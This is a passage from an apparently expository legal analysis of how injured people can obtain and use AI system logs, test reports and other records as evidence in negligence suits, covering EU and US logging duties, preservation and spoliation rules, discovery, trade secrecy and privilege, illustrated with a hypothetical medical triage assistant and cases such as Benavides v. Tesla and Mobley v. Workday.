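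A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's logging duties begin is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore use an assistant it bought in 2026 for years without any logging duty under the Act. In a dispute, whether a log had to exist could depend on whether a model update counts as a significant design change.

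The triage assistant would probably be high-risk. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidance states that systems for triaging emergency patients may qualify. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, adds that under the draft a whole system becomes high-risk if one of its modules has a listed use, so the assistant would be covered even if it mostly books appointments. If the assistant also counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, the logging rules could be limited. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new provision allowing limits on Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for such products where equivalent sector rules exist. That range includes Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so the clinic's duty would remain.

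The July amendments also let the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, order some companies to keep data while it investigates them. This power mainly covers companies that build a system on their own model, which the triage vendor did not do. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

### Logging duties in the United States

No general federal law requires a company to log its AI system's inputs and outputs. The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires clinics and their contractors to record activity in systems that hold electronic health information. That rule is meant to catch people who misuse patients' data, and it does not list what a company must record about a model's behaviour. Federal rules require airliners to carry flight recorders, but for cars they mostly specify what a crash recorder must capture if the manufacturer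 chooses to fit one.

Two states have come closer, for other kinds of harm. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep employment records, including data from automated decision systems, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The rule would help a rejected job applicant but not the triage patient.

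Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one on technology that materially influences consequential decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* says developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years, and developers must begin supplying documentation to deployers on 1 January 2027. PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189, the AI decision law that rewrites the rules* notes that the developers' records include version identifiers and changelogs. These would help an expert identify the model. However, advice to wait until morning may not count as a consequential decision, and compliance records need not include a transcript of any call. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that only the state's attorney general, not an injured person, can enforce the duty, and that existing claims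 such as negligence survive.

An American patient harmed by the triage assistant therefore depends on the records the vendor chose to keep. Her best argument is that the standard of care required logging even without a statute, because a reasonably careful vendor would have logged and reviewed its urgent calls.

### Turning a log into evidence

Before a jury can consider a log, the party offering it must authenticate it by showing enough for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. This standard is easy to meet. An engineer can testify about how the vendor's system writes its entries, or a qualified person can certify the log in writing under federal rules in force since 2017. One of those rules covers records generated by an electronic process, and another covers copies whose digital fingerprints match the original's.

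*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, surveyed federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 on a related method, describing a process or system and showing that it produces accurate results. It found only nineteen, and the party offering the evidence had relied on that method in just two. Thirteen discussed the testimony of a witness with knowledge. A vague certificate can still fail. In one of the nineteen cases, a Mississippi court refused to accept data on a UPS truck's movements because the supporting certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

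The log must also satisfy the rule against hearsay, which excludes most out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. American courts have generally held that a machine's automatic output is not hearsay, because only a person can make a statement. In any case, the patient offers the assistant's reply to show what she heard, not to prove that the advice was right. She can also use written comments by the vendor's staff against the vendor, because they count as its own statements.

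A vendor that offers its staff's comments in its own defence usually needs the business-records exception to the hearsay rule. It has to show that someone with knowledge made the record near the time of the event, that the company regularly made and kept such records, and that nothing suggests they are untrustworthy. In 1943 the US Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record because the railway had prepared it mainly for litigation. A reconstruction of the call that the vendor wrote after hearing from the patient's lawyer could fail for the same reason. English courts are more relaxed, admitting hearsay in civil cases and allowing a company officer to certify a business record.

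A log admitted as evidence can still be wrong, and the company with the most to lose from it usually runs the server. A hash chain partly solves this problem. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing a single character of the data changes the fingerprint completely. Each log entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who edits an old entry must recompute every fingerprint that follows. The vendor could do that, since it holds the whole file. To rule this out, it would have to send each day's last fingerprint to someone else, such as the clinic or a timestamping service. The assistant handles about 550 messages a day, and one 64-character fingerprint would be enough to reveal a later change to any of them.

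A digital signature adds proof of which key signed an entry, but a company can sign a false entry as easily as a true one. Neither technique reveals a call that the system never recorded. The patient's telephone bill can show such a call, and a four-minute call that appears on the bill but not in the log is strong evidence that the log is incomplete.

Germany's Civil Code requires any correction to a patient's medical file to leave the original entry legible. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice held that an electronic file does not count as an indication that the doctor took the recorded steps if the software doesn't show later changes. An American judge would more likely admit such a file and let the lawyers argue about how much weight it deserves.

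### The duty to preserve

American courts expect anyone who reasonably anticipates a lawsuit to keep the relevant evidence, whether or not a statute requires the record. In England, lawyers must tell their clients to preserve documents, including electronic ones due for deletion, as soon as litigation is in prospect.

Suppose the triage vendor deletes its call logs after 30 days. The patient spends two weeks in hospital and first sees a lawyer in her seventh week, after the log is gone. If nobody had told the vendor or the clinic about her injury, neither had reason to expect a claim, so deleting the log broke no duty to preserve it. But if the hospital called the clinic on the second day to ask who told a woman with a blood clot to wait, the clinic's duty probably began then.

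Lawyers send a preservation letter so that no one can dispute when the duty to keep evidence began. In this case, the letter should identify the call by time and telephone number, list the ten items in the table above, and ask the vendor to suspend automatic deletion. It should also ask for the test report and earlier complaints. A separate letter should ask the developer to keep the model version. A company outside the lawsuit often has no duty to keep evidence until it receives a subpoena. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) notes that such companies also have stronger protection against compelled access. A patient who thinks the model itself was at fault may therefore have to sue the developer early to keep the weights from being lost.

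She can also ask for her own record before suing anyone. In Britain, data protection law generally entitles her to a copy of her personal data within a month. HIPAA gives American patients a similar right to their medical records, though a clinic might dispute that the assistant's log is a medical record. She also has a duty to preserve evidence, so she should keep the phone. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a driver's suit over an airbag because his side had let the wrecked car go before General Motors could inspect it.

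In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have preserved for litigation but lost because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it. If other discovery can replace the information, for example because a clinic has a copy, the rule provides no remedy. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear how the evidence was lost. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

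Some federal courts used to allow an adverse inference when a party lost evidence through negligence. The 2015 version of the rule ended that, partly because companies were keeping too much data for fear of sanctions. Intent is hard to prove against a company whose software deletes everything on schedule, though the schedule is no defence once the company can foresee a lawsuit. In litigation over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had let employees' chats be deleted after 24 hours despite its duty to keep them. He later told jurors that they could infer the missing chats were unfavourable to Google, and they found for its opponent, Epic Games.

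State courts follow their own rules. California's standard jury instruction allows the inference when a party intentionally concealed or destroyed evidence, so California treats careless deletion much as federal courts do.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

Privacy law and good security practice call for companies to delete data they no longer need. This conflicted with the duty to preserve evidence in the copyright suits that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase, which it normally removed within 30 days. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall were especially likely to delete their chats.

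OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users with no connection to the case. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order did not cover business customers with the strictest retention terms. It stopped applying to new data on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved. The publishers' access to those logs was a separate dispute.

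An injured patient needs far less data preserved. Her own call is easy to store, and she has every reason to consent. Privacy becomes a problem again if she wants strangers' calls to show how often the assistant gave bad advice to callers like her, because those calls contain medical information. A court could order the vendor to separate the chest-pain calls, remove names and numbers, and store them securely until it rules on access. That would preserve a few thousand records at most, whereas the OpenAI order covered the chats of a large share of ChatGPT's users.

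### Benavides v. Tesla

The most expensive dispute so far over a record of an automated system's behaviour arose from a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked SUV.

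Their lawyers wanted the data Tesla calls a collision snapshot, which recorded what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. Tesla maintained that it did not have it. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, drawing on a Washington Post investigation, reports that the lawyers recovered the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024. Tesla suggested switching them on to see what remained. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, strongly objected because powering up a computer can overwrite its data. He found the snapshot. According to The Spokesman-Review, it showed that the cameras had detected the young woman. He did not testify, and Tesla denied hiding anything.

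The snapshot helped the plaintiffs in the same way that the input row of the table would help the triage patient. It showed that the system had detected the danger and driven on, rather than failing to detect it, which was hard for Tesla to explain by blaming only the driver.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded compensation of $19.5 million to the Benavides estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked that court to vacate the verdict and reject what it sees as a new duty to adopt non-standard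 car features. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

The plaintiffs sued over a defective product, so the verdict is not a finding of negligence, but it shows how much can depend on a company's claim that a record is missing. The plaintiffs could test Tesla's claim because the computer was in police storage and a determined outsider could open it. The triage patient has no such device to examine, because her call ran on servers that belong to the vendor and the developer. If they say the log is gone, she can check that claim only against their other records and their staff's testimony.

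### When the record is gone

Courts have several ways to stop a defendant from benefiting when evidence is missing. The most familiar is an adverse inference under Rule 37(e), which has limits even when the patient gets one. Jurors might presume that the missing log showed her reporting chest pain and breathlessness. They could not presume what a careful vendor would have done about those symptoms, or that earlier treatment would have saved her, because no log would have recorded either.

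California went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool with nobody watching. The motel had neither a lifeguard nor the sign the law then required in place of one. The family could not show how the two had drowned, or that a lifeguard would have saved them. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof on causation to the motel, reasoning that its breach had removed both the swimmers' protection and the witness who could have explained their deaths.

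A monitored log is much like that lifeguard. Staff who review urgent calls can catch a recurring error before it hurts the next caller, and the same log later shows what happened. The patient would have to prove that a careful vendor would have kept and reviewed such a log, and that the review had a substantial chance of exposing the fault before her call. At two wrong answers a day, that chance is plausible for an assistant that had been running for a year and much less so for one in its first week. A log that nobody reads until a lawsuit provides evidence but can't prevent harm, so a court could fairly refuse to extend *Haft* to it. Courts have also applied *Haft* sparingly, and it does not relieve a plaintiff of proving breach.

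*Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an English case about a ship's crew member with hearing loss, concerned missing evidence of the breach itself. His employer should have measured the noise on its ships but never did, so nobody could show how loud they had been. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes relevant evidence hard or impossible to obtain risks adverse findings. Judges should then view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The burden of proof stays with the claimant, and later courts have declined to draw an adverse inference where other evidence filled the gap.

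*Keefe* would carry over to AI fairly well, because it covers records the defendant never made. A judge could accept the patient's account of the call over the vendor's assurance that the assistant always refers callers with chest pain. The obstacle is showing that the vendor had a duty to keep a record. Safety rules required the steamship company to measure noise, but no English statute requires the vendor to log calls, so the patient would need expert evidence that careful vendors do. *Keefe* also helps only a claimant who has some evidence for the judge to treat generously. The patient's memory may be enough to prove what she heard, but not which model version answered.

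Under section 630h of the German Civil Code, if a medically necessary step does not appear in the patient's file, or the provider failed to keep the file for the required ten years, the court must presume that the provider did not take that step. The provider can rebut the presumption. The patient does not have to show intent or explain why the entry is missing. For example, if careful practice required a nurse to call back anyone with chest pain, and the file records no call, the clinic would have to prove that one took place.

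The rule binds the party providing treatment, so it would cover the clinic but not the vendor or the developer. It also helps only with omissions. If a nurse's call is not in the record, a court can presume it never happened, but there is no comparable presumption about what a missing system prompt contained. A legislature could write an equivalent rule for AI, under which a court presumes that a required safety check did not run if the log does not show it. The EU's product liability directive already contains a presumption against defendants who refuse to disclose evidence, but that is different from failing to record it.

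The four rules produce very different results depending on why the triage log is missing.

| Why there is no log | Rule 37(e) | *Haft* | *Keefe* | Section 630h, against the clinic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor never logged calls | No remedy, because nothing was lost | Possible, if careful vendors log and review calls | Possible, if careful vendors log calls | Presumption applies to any necessary step missing from the file |
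| Routine deletion before anyone expected a claim | No remedy | Possible but weaker, since staff could have reviewed the calls first | Possible, if 30 days was carelessly short | Same |
| Careless deletion after the lawyer's letter | Measures to cure the harm, with no presumption | Unlikely to add anything | Likely | Same |
| Deletion to keep the log from the court | Presumption against the vendor, or judgment for the patient | Unnecessary | Strong inference | Same |

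Under American law, a vendor that logs every call and loses one record faces a sanctions hearing, while a vendor that logs nothing falls outside Rule 37(e) because it has no electronic record to lose. The vendor with the worse practice is therefore in the safer legal position, unless a court treats the failure to log as careless in itself.

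## Obtaining training, evaluation and incident records from the defendant

In American courts, the patient gets a copy of the vendor's log through discovery, which follows a fairly fixed order and lets the defendant object at almost every step.

### From the complaint to the subpoena

The complaint must first survive a motion to dismiss. In federal court it must allege facts that make the claim plausible, which takes more than suspicion but less than proof. The patient can't yet allege the 4-in-1,000 result. She can allege what she told the assistant, what it answered, how the vendor advertised the product, and that ordinary medical advice sends anyone with chest pain and breathlessness to hospital.

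Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruiting software without success. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he claims that the software's AI screening discriminates by race, age and disability. According to Cen and colleagues, a federal court in California let those claims proceed in July 2024 partly because one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. In a June 2026 ruling described by Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Judge Rita Lin was still deciding which claims could continue.

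Other plaintiffs wait years before they can request records. Tawainna Anderson sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that the app had recommended. A trial court dismissed the suit in 2022 under Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and an appeals court revived it in 2024. In spring 2026 the case had still not reached discovery. English courts can partly remedy this delay by ordering a likely defendant to disclose specific documents before a claim begins.

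Once the case is under way, the patient sends document requests. The vendor has 30 days to respond, and must produce the requested documents in its "possession, custody, or control" or explain its objections. She can then question witnesses under oath in depositions. She can also list topics and require the vendor to send someone prepared to answer on its behalf, which is useful when she doesn't know who ran the tests.

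The defendant's answers need checking. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors, Meta's corporate witness testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded from a pirate library. In April 2025 Meta produced a former employee's logs of those downloads. The plaintiffs learned of a central database showing Meta's approvals of training data only because a document they had received linked to it. The judge allowed further discovery in November 2025, almost five months after he ruled for Meta on the main copyright question.

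Code, data and models are usually inspected under a protective order, in which the judge limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. If the vendor refuses a request, the patient must try to settle the disagreement before filing a motion to compel.

A plaintiff also has to pursue these records promptly. In *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but subpoenaed none of them. They also appeared to have left whole volumes of documents unopened for months, and they never filed a brief that the magistrate judge had requested on the bias-testing data.

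A plaintiff can subpoena records from a company she has not sued, which in the triage case could be the developer. The rules require her to avoid burdening it unduly, and the judge must protect it from significant expense. Her subpoena should therefore be short, asking for the developer's warnings to the vendor, its own tests of the model's medical advice, and the record of which model version was in use that evening.

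### Relevance and proportionality

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows discovery of any unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. In judging proportionality, courts consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the discovery would help resolve the issues, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit.

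When a judge decides whether a request for evidence is proportionate, the vendor's exclusive hold on its test results counts in the patient's favour, but the size of her claim may not. If the claim is worth $500,000, few judges would make the vendor spend $400,000 searching five years of staff email, but most would order it to hand over a test report that takes an afternoon to find. The legal scholar Linda Mullenix, whom Cen and colleagues cite, warns that although proportionality can protect poor litigants from being outspent, it can equally give rich defendants an excuse to withhold evidence.

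A judge who can't tell whether a search is worth its cost can order a sample. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment case, the court ordered the bank to restore some of its backup tapes before deciding about the rest, and it made the plaintiff pay part of the cost. The judge in the triage case could likewise order 300 chest-pain calls first, and more only if the sample turned up bad advice.

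### Which records to ask for first

A plaintiff with a limited budget should start with the records that show what the company knew and decided.

| Rank | Record | What it could prove in the triage case | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test results and release decisions | The vendor knew that 4 answers in 1,000 were wrong, and a named manager accepted that | Privilege, if lawyers ran the tests |
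| 2 | Incident reports and user complaints | What the vendor learned after release, and whether it acted | Other patients' privacy |
| 3 | Safety staff's objections | Someone recognised the danger or proposed a precaution | Scattered through email and chat |
| 4 | Fine-tuning data, the examples used to adapt the model to a task | The examples taught the assistant to discourage hospital visits | Needs an expert to interpret |
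| 5 | Pretraining data, the huge text collection the model first learned from | Seldom anything about one call | Size, secrecy, and the developer holds it |
| 6 | Source code | A programming error stopped a transfer or a filter | Trade secrecy |
| 7 | Weights | Little that anyone can read from them | The developer's most valuable secret |

Evaluation records usually matter more than the model's weights because breach concerns a decision the vendor made. The 4-in-1,000 error rate can be used directly to compare the cost of a filter with the harm it prevents, and the date on the report shows that the vendor had the figure before it released the assistant. An expert who had the weights would still need to run the model on thousands of messages to estimate the error rate, and wouldn't learn whether anyone at the company knew it. That testing requires access to the working system, which the vendor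 can give without handing over the weights.

A defendant's answer that it ran no tests can be as useful to the plaintiff as a test report. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets. They obtained its training data and the weight given to each variable. When they asked for its accuracy and bias tests, they learned that the state had never done any. In a negligence suit, that answer would support an allegation that the defendant tested too little.

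The order changes when ordinary software caused the failure. If the assistant tried to transfer the call to a nurse and a programming error dropped it, the source code is the best evidence. But even the code may not explain a result. When Houston teachers sued over a program that scored them on their pupils' results, their expert saw part of the code under a protective order and still couldn't reproduce the scores, because each one depended on data about every other teacher.

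The triage patient's first five requests to the vendor might read as follows.

1. Every test of the assistant's answers to callers reporting urgent symptoms, before or after release, with the test messages, the results and the version tested.
2. Documents recording the decision to release the assistant for urgent calls, including risk assessments, approvals, changes to the launch schedule, and any objection or request for more testing by staff.
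3. Complaints, incident reports and internal reviews about unsafe advice, from release to the date of this request, with what the vendor did about each.
4. The complete log of the plaintiff's call, including the audio, system prompt, model version, settings, filter scores and attempted transfers.
5. Documents about any filter, rule or nurse transfer that the vendor considered for urgent symptoms, including its price, expected effect, false-alarm rate, and the reason for adopting or rejecting it.

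None of these requests requires the plaintiff to know that a particular document exists, and none covers code or weights, so the vendor has less to object to. The fifth would supply most of the numbers for a cost comparison, and it also covers safeguards the vendor added after the injury. Federal evidence rules stop her from using those safeguards to prove negligence, but she can still obtain the documents, and she can use them at trial if the vendor disputes that the safeguards were feasible.

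### The circular demand for justification

Cen and colleagues studied how companies and public bodies resist requests for such records. They started with a law school casebook, news reports and cases they already knew, then followed citations and searched with AI legal research tools. They coded thirteen cases or groups of cases for ten recurring features, such as a claim of trade secrecy or a dispute over deleted logs. The sample is not random, and many rulings on access are hard to find in court files, so the study can't show how often requests fail overall. Only one of the thirteen entries, the TikTok suit, includes a negligence claim.

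The paper found that the party holding the evidence makes two kinds of argument: that the other side has not shown why it needs the material, and that secrecy, privacy or cost protects the material regardless of need. Together these can block a plaintiff's request, because the document she needs often contains her reason for needing it. For example, if the patient asks for tests on chest-pain messages, the vendor may reply that she has no grounds for thinking the assistant handled them badly, when her best grounds would be in the test report. The paper calls this the "privatization of proof".

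Not having seen the defendant's records hurts a plaintiff most when her complaint has to survive dismissal and when a court treats the records as especially sensitive. For an ordinary test report in a civil suit, Rule 26 requires her only to show relevance and proportionality, which she can do without knowing the test's result.

The study lists seven things that the company usually has and the plaintiff lacks: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure (the software tools for running and testing a model). A patient who obtained the model's weights would still need suitable servers and someone who knew how to run the model, and independent experts are scarce, yet people arguing about access tend to concentrate on the model and the data. Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so good documentation and a chance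 to run tests may serve a plaintiff as well as the code would.

### TrueAllele

Cen and colleagues' most systematic evidence comes from criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. Its maker, Cybergenetics, keeps the source code secret. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which a defendant tried to obtain the code, and courts declined to order its disclosure in 21. The pattern held under several legal tests for scientific evidence.

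In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the code. It reasoned that the defence expert already understood the method, which patents and published articles described, and that existing studies were enough to assess the program's reliability. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order. It noted that the company or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that Mark Perlin, the program's developer, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed ones. The version used against Pickett was also newer than every study the state cited.

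Pickett's lawyers, unlike Chubbs's, could cite the example of FST, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had used. Another court had ordered the release of its code, and reviewers found that the program silently dropped some of the genetic data, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. None of the earlier validation studies had revealed this. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics had proposed letting the defence read its code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The *Pickett* court found that those terms made a meaningful review impossible.

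The triage patient probably faces less difficulty than the 21 refusals suggest. In those prosecutions, the defendants wanted code from an owner who was not a party, so that they could challenge an expert's testimony. The patient is suing the vendor directly and wants its test report. The *Chubbs* reasoning could still hurt her if a judge accepted a published product description in place of internal records. She could respond with the argument that succeeded in *Pickett*, that a description of a method doesn't show how well a particular version of it works.

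### A three-part test for access

Cen and colleagues build on existing rules to propose a test for judges deciding such disputes.

1. The judge compares what each side can reach. The request fails if the plaintiff could already prove her claim, or if she could not prove it even with everything the defendant has.
2. The judge compares two ratios of benefit to risk. One is for the access requested, and the other is for a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high as the baseline's.
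3. The defendant may offer a substitute that is as useful for the plaintiff's purpose and has at least as good a ratio. It could even accept an adverse inference instead of giving access.

Benefit means what the plaintiff would have to spend to recreate the access herself. Risk means what the defendant could lose by granting access, multiplied by the probability of that loss.

The patient easily passes the first step because the vendor has the test report and she does not. For the second step, suppose the baseline is permission to run the same version of the assistant on test messages. Recreating that system would cost her $200,000, and the vendor puts its risk at $10,000, so the ratio is 20. Recreating the test report would cost her $100,000, because she would have to write several thousand messages and pay doctors to mark the answers. The vendor's risk from disclosing the report is $2,000,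 so the ratio is 50, which is above the baseline, and the request passes. If the vendor offered a one-page summary instead, the summary would fail the third step because it would not show which messages got wrong answers.

The method is unreliable for model weights because the result depends on the chance of a leak, which nobody can measure precisely enough. Suppose the weights would cost $100 million to recreate, and a leak would cost the developer $20 billion. If the chance of a leak is 1 per cent, the ratio is 0.5 and the request fails. If it is 1 in 100,000, the ratio is 500 and the request passes. The result changes at 1 in 4,000. The benefit figure is also misleading, since the weights are very expensive to recreate but nearly useless for proving what the vendor knew. The paper leaves out the chance that the material would prove the claim because nobody can know it in advance. It also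 doesn't specify whether the defendant's risk includes losing the lawsuit, which would make the most damning documents the hardest to get.

Choosing the baseline is harder still. Anyone can already telephone the assistant, so the vendor might say that letting her test it carries a risk of only $100. The baseline ratio would then rise to 2,000, and the request for the test report would fail. That outcome seems wrong, probably because the baseline suits other kinds of claim. The paper's worked examples concern copyright and discrimination, where a plaintiff can show much of the wrong by running the system. Running the triage assistant reproduces the bad advice but doesn't show the vendor's decision to release it. For negligence, the minimum access should therefore include the test results and the release documents. A request for them would then pass, because a request for the minimum always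 does.

### Trade secrets and burden

American law gives trade secrets no absolute protection in discovery. Judges usually order disclosure with restrictions, so the parties fight over the restrictions. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would not hand over its training data but let the newspapers' lawyers search it on two virtual machines in a controlled environment that the court called "the sandbox". On 14 November 2024, after the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and results stored on one machine. Cen and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed the way the plaintiffs had used the sandbox. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and file names, so the plaintiffs could no longer rely on it to trace their articles.

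The parties later agreed that OpenAI would search for the newspapers' web addresses and for matching six-word sequences. This gave the work to the company that knew the data, but the search would miss paraphrased articles. If the triage vendor offers a sandbox, the patient's lawyer should ask for the right to export results every day.

Burden is a stronger objection when the request is broad. The *Kadrey* judge refused to order Meta to produce the raw material behind its fine-tuning data, relying on Meta's own technical paper, which described that material as "massive" compared with what Meta had used. A court was less receptive to the burden objection in litigation over MiDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud. The state agency estimated that checking contractors' emails for privileged material would cost $1.5 million, and it proposed to produce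 claimants' files by printing them screen by screen and scanning the pages. Opposing lawyers said a single database query could export the files. The court rejected the cost argument and held that whoever controls a data system has the main duty to propose how to search it.

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* had a more mixed result. Patients' families claim that the insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care after hospital stays, although its policies promised decisions by clinical staff. The court allowed discovery about how the company developed, approved and used nH Predict, but refused requests for its data, rules, source code and medical guidelines. This suits a negligence plaintiff fairly well, because the records most useful to her are among those the court allowed.

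### User privacy and public access

So far, courts have tended to respond to privacy objections by ordering redacted or anonymised records rather than refusing disclosure. In December 2025 the court in the New York Times litigation ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs.

A separate dispute over sealing arises when a party files the logs in court, because American court files are normally open to the public. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, in California, refused to keep sealed the ChatGPT conversations of the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge found a "blanket" sealing request particularly inappropriate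 when the press had already published many of the exchanges. She set release for 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives.

OpenAI had relied on British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that restricts providers from disclosing users' messages. The judge noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding could matter beyond sealing, because companies covered by the Act can use it to resist civil subpoenas for the contents of messages. But she did not rule that the Act can never apply to ChatGPT, so another defendant could make a better argument that it does.

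### Privilege

Attorney-client privilege is the most serious obstacle to obtaining the records at the top of the ranking. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* describes the order of 29 May 2026 in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Workday had stated that its lawyers selected the data, that the testing was for legal advice rather than business purposes, and that it had not given the data to any regulator. Workday had also published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but the judge held that mentioning the tests outside court did not waive the privilege.

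The ruling is striking because privilege normally protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. Favro, in *AI Governance*, explains that the judge treated the data as the lawyers' selection, which could reveal their thinking, and withheld it while accepting that it had some value as evidence. Favro contrasts this with the OpenAI copyright litigation, where a court refused to protect a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs because it was a business document that lawyers had done little to create.

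The triage vendor's pre-release test looks more like the spreadsheet. Engineers ran it to decide whether the product was ready, and copying a lawyer on the emails would not change that purpose. A vendor whose lawyers directed every safety test might have a stronger claim to privilege, but a company generally can't use privileged tests to show that it was careful while refusing to let the other side see them. If all its testing is privileged, it may have little left to show the jury. The patient's lawyer should demand a privilege log, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it, and ask early whether the vendor means to rely on any of its tests.

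### "A human made the decision"

Defendants also argue that the AI's output was only advice and that a person made the decision. If a court accepts this early, the system's records become irrelevant. In *Lokken*, UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery and begin with whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The plaintiffs could have moved on to expert evidence and the wider group of patients only if they survived a ruling on that question. The magistrate judge refused in September 2025, partly because the plan would have meant litigating the whole case for the named patients first.

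The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's prediction and disciplined staff who departed from it. Records of how often staff overrode the prediction, and what happened to them when they did, could disprove this in a way that signatures on the denials could not. A request for the same kind of records would also work in the triage case if the vendor claimed that the clinic's nurses were supervising the assistant.

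The insurer State Farm had more success with a staged approach in *Huskey v. State Farm*, where Black homeowners allege that its automated tools subjected their claims to extra scrutiny. The first phase of discovery covered only which tools existed. It produced about 14,700 pages, and State Farm's lawyers objected when witnesses were asked how the tools worked. State Farm then argued that the court should decide on that record whether the plaintiffs could sue as a group. In June 2025 the court refused and ordered the second phase to go ahead.

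*Mobley* shows how limits on discovery can later become arguments about proof. In the May 2026 order, Judge Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on job applicants. Workday stored the data, but its contracts gave it no right to obtain the data on demand, so it did not have legal "control" of it. Some customers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce federal workforce reports about its own staff, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

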